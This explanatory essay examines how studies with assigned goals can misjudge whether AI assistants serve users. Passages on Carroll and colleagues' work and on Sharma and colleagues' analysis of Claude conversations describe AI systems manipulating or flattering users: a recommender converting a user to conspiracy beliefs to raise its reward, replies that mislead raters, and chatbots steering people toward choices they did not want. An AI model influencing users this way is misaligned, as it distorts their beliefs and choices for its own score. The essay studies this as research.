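METR listed six ways to continue its research. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade developers to submit all their tasks. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but more developers might refuse to join if they could end up without AI. The other four options were records of everyday use, better questionnaires, tests in which AI agents work alone, and a fixed task assigned to everyone.

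METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

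No participant in the pilot could withhold a task or had to work without AI. But the pilot covers a single task, so the ratio could be quite different for other research. A team at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill raised the same concern about web search studies. Their results may hold for the tasks tested, but researchers don't know which other tasks they apply to. The team began collecting tasks from past search experiments so that researchers could describe and compare them.

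Developers in the pilot withheld tasks mainly because they might have to do them without AI. In a trial that compared two good assistants, participants could still bring their own work and would have much less reason to withhold any of it. Such a trial wouldn't show how much AI helps compared with working without it, but researchers who want to know which assistant serves people better don't need that comparison.

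### Designs that leave part of the goal open

Experimenters can also assign a goal but let participants fill in more of it. In the late 1990s the information scientist Pia Borlund developed simulated work tasks for testing search systems. The participant reads a short story about a situation that calls for information, then decides what to look for and which results are useful. For the gift study, the story might be that your father is about to turn 60, hikes most weekends and rarely buys anything for himself.

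The story gives participants less help than a task sheet does, because it doesn't supply a product, a budget or a place to stop. Borlund advised writing stories that participants could identify with, and having the same people search for something they really needed as a comparison. Russell and Grimes later gave similar advice to include both kinds of task. Participants still have no stake in the father's present, though some may fill in the missing details by thinking of their own father. That would make their choices more realistic but harder for the experimenter to score.

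In interview-based tasks, a researcher asks each participant beforehand what they have to get done and writes a task from the answers. The participant then has a reason to care, and the researcher has a written target. But the interview can also help participants work out what they want, which is part of the assistant's job. A buyer who starts with no idea what to get may finish the interview with a budget and a shortlist, having answered the questions a good assistant would have asked. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking only for a rough description beforehand and saving the detailed questions until after the session.

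Researchers could also interview one group of people and assign their most common needs to another group as tasks. These tasks would be more typical of what people want than those an experimenter would probably invent, and all participants could work on the same ones. But participants would again be working only from a task sheet, without a need of their own.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, researchers tried to give their holiday, slide and budget tasks personal stakes. For example, they told participants to make slides they would be willing to present, which gave them a reason to inspect the result. The 20-minute limit weakened these stakes, because people seldom settle things they care about that quickly. The researchers deliberately picked simple tasks, and most participants completed them, so the study is better evidence of people's complaints than of how often agents fail at harder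 work.

Another approach is to record what people do anyway and ask them about it afterwards. For *User Behaviour and Task Characteristics*, He and Yilmaz (2017) installed a browser extension on participants' laptops for five days. Every evening, participants could delete anything they didn't want to share, and they labelled the rest by task. At the end, they rated 5 to 10 of their tasks for importance, urgency and difficulty, and rated their satisfaction with the search.

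The labels reveal activity that search logs miss, since participants typed no search query in 41% of the tasks. Tasks with similar descriptions could also differ greatly in difficulty and other respects, so a label alone is little evidence of what a person needed.

Annotated logs solve the problem of artificial goals almost completely, but they have selection effects. People may delete their most personal searches, and He and Yilmaz let participants pick which tasks to rate. Researchers also cannot establish from the logs that an assistant caused a good outcome unless they randomise which assistant people use during the week. Such an experiment would be fairly practical for chatbots.

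### Randomising the right to choose

None of these designs directly measures how much an assigned goal distorts a result. To find out, researchers could randomise both which chatbot participants use and whether they bring a task or receive one. If chatbot A led chatbot B by 10 points on a satisfaction scale with assigned tasks, but by 2 points with participants' own tasks, then assigning the tasks would have increased A's lead by 8 points. This calculation works even if self-chosen tasks are harder, as long as participants name their tasks before learning which chatbot they will use.

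Medical researchers use a related design to study patients' preferences. They randomly divide patients into two groups, one in which patients may choose their treatment and another in which they receive one at random. Researchers could use the same design with chatbots to learn how well an assistant works for people who would never have picked it.

Say that people in the second group who receive chatbot A rate it 5.0 out of 7 on average. In the group with a choice, 60% pick A and rate it 5.8. If choosing has no effect of its own, then the people who would have turned A down must rate it *r*, where:

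5.0 = 0.6 × 5.8 + 0.4 × *r*

This gives *r* = 3.8. A team that saw only the 5.0 would miss that A works well for people who want it and poorly for everyone else.

The assumption that choosing has no effect is the weak point, because people tend to be more motivated when they have a choice. If choosing alone added 0.3 points to the ratings, the corrected figure would be 5.5 instead of 5.8, and *r* would rise to about 4.3. Researchers could test this by giving some people the chatbot they wanted without telling them that their preference had decided which one they got.

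### Scoring a goal that only the participant knows

Peng and colleagues could score the web server with 12 tests. Most people's own tasks don't come with tests, and even when they do, passing them may not be enough. METR reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a well-known benchmark.

In METR's first trial, developers worked until they were satisfied, and another developer then usually reviewed the result. This works well when other people share the goal and are affected by the outcome. An employer can also judge the work. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. When the task is buying a present for a father, he is the obvious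 judge. Researchers could ask the buyer a month later whether the father uses the present, although that will also depend on the weather and whether the strap broke.

Often the participant is the only possible judge, so it matters what researchers ask them. People are poor at estimating how much an assistant helped. METR's developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, while participants in the Copilot experiment estimated a gain of 35% when the measured gain was 56%. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and found benefits more often in developers' perceptions than in objective measures.

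People's estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on the wording of the question. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast. The median answers about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. All these questions require people to imagine a month without AI, whereas a buyer only has to know their father to say whether a present suits him. Researchers should therefore trust participants' judgements of a result more than their estimates of what the assistant contributed.

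Participants can also judge results without knowing which chatbot produced them. A researcher could take the buyer's opening request, get a shortlist of presents from each of two chatbots, and show the buyer both lists without naming the chatbots. This prevents the buyer from favouring the chatbot they expect to be better, but it doesn't measure any benefit from the conversation. For live conversations, each person can bring several tasks and use a randomly chosen chatbot for each, so that generous and harsh raters affect both chatbots equally.

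Comparing scores for very different goals is harder. Clinicians have used goal attainment scaling for this since the late 1960s. Before treatment begins, patient and clinician describe five levels of success, from −2 (much worse than expected) to +2 (much better), with 0 as the expected result. Someone buying a gift for their father might define 0 as a present he uses now and then, +2 as one he uses every week, and −2 as one he returns. This puts scores for presents and tax bills on a common scale, though a person with low expectations will find it easier to reach +2.

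Descriptions written in advance can also go out of date as people work. Becker and colleagues found that developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. Some may have decided to do more than they had planned, or the AI may have written longer code. A time limit or a test can't distinguish between these explanations, but the developer can say whether the extra code was worth having. Researchers could let participants rewrite their five levels at the end and record scores on both versions. Someone who planned to buy their father a watch but booked him a hiking trip instead would score badly on the first version. They would score well on the second, unless the chatbot had talked them into a trip he didn't want.

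## What assigned-goal studies can show about alignment

Studies seldom let people bring, revise and judge their own goals, so the evidence that an assistant serves its users well usually comes from assigned ones. Suppose more participants in the watch study find a suitable watch with a chatbot than without it. To conclude that the chatbot serves its users, the researchers need three further claims:

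- People would benefit as much if the goals were their own.
- People outside the study have similar goals.
- Users would endorse what the chatbot does for them, and not only because it changed what they want.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. Real gift buyers might check the chatbot's answers less carefully, need gift ideas more often than help finding a watch, or let the chatbot talk them into spending too much. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state which people, tasks, settings and AI systems their findings cover, and what evidence would be needed to apply the findings more broadly.

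### Two reasons for a smaller benefit

An assistant may help people less outside the lab than in it, either because people pursue the same goals differently when the goals are their own, or because they have different goals. These two effects can be separated with a short formula.

Let benefit be how much closer the assistant brings people to their goal, from 0 for no help to 1 for all the help they could want. Sort goals into types, and for each type *g* let L(g) be its share of goals in the laboratory and W(g) its share in the world. Let A(g) be the average benefit when an experimenter assigns the goal and S(g) the average benefit when people choose it themselves. Then:

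Laboratory benefit = Σ L(g) × A(g)

World benefit = Σ W(g) × S(g)

Laboratory benefit − world benefit = Σ W(g) × [A(g) − S(g)] + Σ [L(g) − W(g)] × A(g)

The sum containing A(g) − S(g) is the behaviour term, which compares assigned and self-chosen goals of the same type. The sum containing L(g) − W(g) is the goal-mix term, which compares how common each type is. Here is an example with invented numbers.

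| | Clear goals | Open-ended goals |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the laboratory | 90% | 10% |
| Share in the world | 40% | 60% |
| Benefit when assigned | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Benefit when self-chosen | 0.7 | 0.3 |

- Laboratory benefit: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77
- World benefit: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46
- Behaviour term: 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7) + 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.16
- Goal-mix term: (0.9 − 0.4) × 0.8 + (0.1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.15

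Users would get about 40% less benefit than participants did, even if the researchers had run the study perfectly. The total fall is 0.31 whichever weights are used, but the weights affect how it divides between the behaviour term and the goal-mix term. If the behaviour term used the laboratory's shares instead of the world's, it would be 0.11 and the goal-mix term would be 0.20.

Researchers can correct for the goal mix without recruiting new participants if they report results for each type of goal and can roughly estimate how common each type is outside the laboratory. In the example, reweighting the assigned results gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. Reweighting can also change which assistant looks better. A rival chatbot with a benefit of 0.75 on clear goals and 0.6 on open-ended ones would score lower in the laboratory (0.735 to 0.77) but higher after reweighting (0.66 to 0.62). Reweighting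 can't correct for a type of goal that no participant received, such as checking the times of a familiar bus route in the Pittsburgh study.

Researchers need people with their own goals to measure the behaviour term. The term could even be negative, meaning people benefit more from an assistant when they choose the goal. For example, someone buying a gift for their father can answer a chatbot's questions about him. Shi and colleagues also found that people who had asked for an AI listener benefited more from one than from a human listener.

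Habits probably contribute to the behaviour term too. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users. Users formed their ways of phrasing requests early and soon settled into them, exploring less than an open text box would allow. A participant trying a new chatbot for an hour may still experiment in ways that a regular user no longer does.

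### Who writes the tasks

Researchers rarely know the true mix of goals, but there is evidence that it depends on who writes the tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people to imagine a room containing 25 or 32 everyday items and invent at least three tasks to pass the time there. They gave GPT-4o the same instructions, either alone or with a particular participant's values and thinking style.

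| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation or household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| For more than one player, when someone else was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

When GPT-4o was given a profile that included a person's values, 74% of the tasks it proposed were mental or artistic activities, such as music and writing, while people's tasks were more evenly spread. The profile therefore didn't lead the model to propose what that person would. Raters who didn't know the source still found the model's tasks more novel and slightly more fun, so a research team that asks a language model for study tasks and keeps the most appealing ones could end up with an even less typical mix.

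Lu and colleagues show that two authors given identical instructions can produce very different goals. Their experiment doesn't show what the right mix of goals would be for an AI assistant, because participants had to invent pastimes for an imaginary room and nobody asked them what they would want help with. GPT-4o is also an old model.

Experimenters who write their own tasks have other reasons to depart from ordinary use, such as ease of scoring. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people use AI advice in decisions, found that 45% of the studies gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise and a third simulated the AI instead of building a real one.

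### When the assistant changes the goal

The formula treats people's goals as fixed before the assistant gets involved. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when the assistant can change those goals. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant can't follow both her earlier wishes and her current ones.

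To study such cases, they extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes actions and a single reward function scores the results. In their version, the person also has a cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the assistant takes action *a* in situation *s*, the model gives the probability of each new situation s′ and each new cognitive state θ′:

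T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The person's current state, θ, determines how they value a step in which the assistant's action a changes the situation from s to s′, written R_θ(s, a, s′). The action can also change θ, and so change how the person will judge the assistant's next action. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no strategy is best by the values the person would hold in every state they could reach.

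Suppose a user, Bob, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him some anyway, he values the first exposure at −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each later exposure at +100. Over three rounds, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur scores highest by converting him, although he objected at the start.

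Counting only Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one, even if he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts and find a problem with each.

| Preferences the assistant tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
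| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person has at the start | The person's early views can become locked in |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better ones, and may still influence them |
| Those at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off immediately |
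| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| All of them, so that by none of them is the AI worse than inaction | Doing nothing may again be the only option |

RLHF, the training method based on human ratings, has been compared to satisfying the preferences people have after an interaction. Raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

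These toy examples show what a training objective can reward, not how often real assistants behave that way. Carroll and colleagues don't treat all influence as bad, since people use tutors and therapists partly to change. They point out that people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it, and they hope assistants can reach similarly acceptable compromises. Goals also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people's aims shift over months as their lives and personalities change, which undermines any evaluation that scores an assistant against a fixed preference.

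### What a fixed target leaves out

When an experimenter assigns a goal, a single reward function scores every step, as in the standard model, and the assistant can't change that function. This matters if, for example, a chatbot steers shoppers towards expensive watches. A participant told to spend under $200 has little reason to spend more, and anyone who does will count as a failure. Someone buying a real gift might raise their budget to $600 and be delighted. Their benefit could be 0.3 by the wishes they started with and 0.9 by the wishes they ended with, but the formula allows only one score, S(g). The study could therefore miss the manipulation entirely.

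Regret usually comes after a study has ended. Someone who buys a watch for their father may regret it when the credit card bill arrives or when he leaves it in a drawer, but a participant assigned to buy it never owns the watch and so has no purchase to regret.

A fixed target also removes conflicts between a request and the person's interests. If a task sheet says "order a burger", the participant has no assigned diet that the order could break. The experimenter could add one, but avoiding burgers would then be another instruction, and the participant would feel no temptation. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) notes that an assistant can carry out a request exactly as worded and still do something its user wouldn't accept, because it doesn't know their standing preferences. The benchmark tested eight leading AI agents designed to serve the same person over many sessions. The agents were poor at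 finding out such preferences before they needed them, and instructions to do so helped only a little.

Experiments can detect an assistant's influence if researchers measure what participants believe or want before and after using it, instead of only whether they reached the assigned goal. The sycophancy experiments described earlier detected a change in people's willingness to make amends because the researchers measured that willingness directly.

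### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a user repeatedly asking the chatbot to decide who was right in a quarrel.

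A small Claude model first removed conversations where the issue hardly arose, including purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for harm. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote. The severe rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

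| What the chatbot might distort | Severe potential, per 100,000 conversations | Signs that it happened, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77 | 48 |
| Value judgements | 48 | None found |
| Actions | 17 | 18 |

The last column also covers conversations with only moderate potential, so the figure for actions can exceed the severe one.

At these rates, 1,000 typical conversations recorded in a laboratory study would include, on average, less than one severe case of even the most common kind. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development. A study of coding and shopping tasks would find very few cases, even with many participants.

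Users generally asked for this kind of help, with messages like "what should I do?" and "write this for me", and usually accepted the answer. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when conversations showed signs that someone's actions or value judgements had been distorted, though this is partly circular because those signs included expressions of regret. Ratings stayed above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A satisfaction question at the end of a study would therefore be a poor way to detect the problem.

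The high ratings fit Carroll and colleagues' concern that training on people's approval rewards unwanted influence. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict what raters would like. They had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. However, its choices didn't change the share of such answers much in either direction.

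Some users are unhappy with their own habits once they see them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people treat a chatbot as an authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a relationship. Fifty-two people donated their chat histories, which contained about 140,000 prompts. They underestimated how often they relied on chatbots this way, and many were surprised and dissatisfied when they saw a report on their use. They often said they intended to do it less. The report may have suggested that this was the right reaction, since the researchers had designed it to measure a form of reliance they considered risky.

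The same researchers analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 participants in a longer study of sycophantic chatbots. They found that models biased towards a particular perspective led people to ask more questions of this type. If so, an assistant can change the mix of goals people bring to it. W(g) would then differ between assistants, so researchers couldn't estimate it once and reuse it for every product.

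### Intentions that logs don't record

Researchers who study chat logs are studying people with real goals, but nobody has written those goals down. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a birthday message to their father and sends it unchanged. The transcript would be the same whether they were busy and the message said just what they would have written, or they had wanted to find the words themselves and gave up too soon.

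This makes it hard to say whether the rates are too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues think they missed many cases of actual disempowerment, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so, and because they analysed each conversation separately. But they also accept that relying on someone else's judgement isn't always harmful, so some conversations with high disempowerment potential may have suited the user well. Cheng and Lam's team faced a similar problem and left out messages such as "I am feeling sad", because the words alone don't show whether the person wants advice.

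One solution is to ask people again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), researchers questioned participants repeatedly after a chatbot had advised them, and collected their browsing records. Participants continued to agree with the advice and to report acting on it, but their sense of how much it had influenced them varied. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed what they said. Follow-up questions can thus prompt the reflection they are meant to measure. A control group that received only the final questionnaire would show how much reflection the earlier questions prompted.

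Outside researchers also have limited access to users' conversations with AI assistants. Anthropic says they must rely either on AI companies' analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or on public collections of chats, which skew towards casual use. In spring 2026, it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations through its privacy-preserving tool.

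### When generalising isn't the point

Some experiments don't need to resemble ordinary use. In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics often fault laboratory research for not generalizing to everyday life, even when the experimenters never meant it to. An experimenter may want to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Sometimes an artificial setting makes a result more convincing, because the effect appeared where one would least expect it.

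This defence covers much of the research on assigned goals. The AssistanceZero experiment showed that an assistant can work out a detailed plan just from watching someone build, and that finding holds even though few people need help copying a Minecraft house. Bean and colleagues showed that people can fail to benefit from a chatbot that correctly identifies most of the conditions when tested without them. One well-run study is enough to refute the assumption that a knowledgeable model must make its users knowledgeable too.

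Studies that assign goals show only what can happen. A company that says its assistant serves its users is claiming something about what usually happens to them, so it needs evidence about their own goals. Mook's argument defends an artificial experiment only when the conclusion is limited to what is possible. This limit also applies to alarming results. An experiment in which a chatbot manipulates its user shows that manipulation is possible, and developers may have good reason to prevent it, but the experiment doesn't estimate how many users are affected.

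### How often laboratory and field results agree

Psychology offers some encouragement to researchers who want to generalise from the lab. Gregory Mitchell collected 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses. According to Jarrett's *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (2012), the two sets of effects correlated at 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, but only 0.53 in social psychology.

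The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* reports that in 30 of the 217 comparisons, about one in seven, the field result went in the opposite direction from the lab result. Mitchell concluded that researchers have to judge external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting". He suggested that lab studies of work match field results better because their experimenters try to recreate the workplace, whereas social psychologists more often try to provoke the relevant feelings with different materials.

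Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found similar agreement across 21 pairs of effects from experiments that researchers had run in both settings. The rank correlation was 0.73, so effects that were relatively large in the lab tended to be relatively large in the field. Their published estimate after allowing for measurement noise was 0.80, which *Errata on Coppock and Green (2015)* lowers to 0.73. Coppock and Green caution that the comparisons were chosen haphazardly, which may have distorted the result.

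A high correlation between laboratory and field effects doesn't mean that the effects are the same size. If three effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the laboratory and half as large in the field, the correlation is still 1. Likewise, an assistant's benefit could fall from 0.77 to 0.46 without changing the correlation if other assistants' benefits fell in proportion. Such shrinkage is a real possibility, since Maier and colleagues found a much smaller average effect of AI on productivity in companies than in laboratory experiments.

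These comparisons also vary the setting, not who chose the goal. Employees in field studies often work towards targets their manager set, so lab and field results in research on work could agree partly because both involve assigned goals. Nobody has yet compiled a similar collection of effects measured with both assigned and self-chosen goals.

### Whether failure is stronger evidence than success

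If an assigned task is easier than ordinary use, failing it seems to be stronger evidence than passing it. An assistant that can't find a watch under $200 when asked for exactly that probably won't do better with a vague request. One that can find the watch may still be useless to someone who only knows that they need a gift.

Bayes' rule shows when this reasoning works. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be good or poor at serving its users, and that one participant tries an easy assigned task with it. A good assistant lets the participant succeed 95% of the time and a poor one 70% of the time:

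- After a success, the probability that the assistant is good is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or 58%.
- After a failure, it is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), or 14%.

The success raises the probability by 8 percentage points and the failure lowers it by 36. But these figures hold only if the assistant is to blame for every failure. Participants may also fail because they misread the sheet, lose interest or submit anything to collect the fee. The table shows how the figures change if some attempts would fail for these reasons with any assistant.

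| Attempts that participants spoil | Probability of a good assistant after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 14% |
| 20% | 58% | 35% |
| 50% | 58% | 45% |

A success is equally strong evidence in every row, because spoiled attempts never succeed, but a failure is weaker evidence the more attempts participants spoil. When they spoil about 40% of attempts, success and failure are equally informative. Above that rate, success is the stronger evidence.

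A control group, like the one in the medical trial, helps separate the assistant's failures from the participants'. Withheld tasks, like those in METR's second trial, can also make an assistant look worse than it is.

Task difficulty matters as much as motivation. If a good assistant succeeds at a hard task 40% of the time and a poor one 5%, a success raises the probability that the assistant is good from 50% to 89%, while a failure lowers it only to 39%. Participants in the AssistanceZero study couldn't tell the assistant what they were building, which made the task hard, so the result is relatively strong evidence of skill at inferring goals.

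An assigned task may be harder than a real one for an assistant that relies on asking questions, because the participant doesn't know the answers. If the assistant fails when a participant is shopping for an invented father, that is weak evidence of how well it would serve someone shopping for their own.
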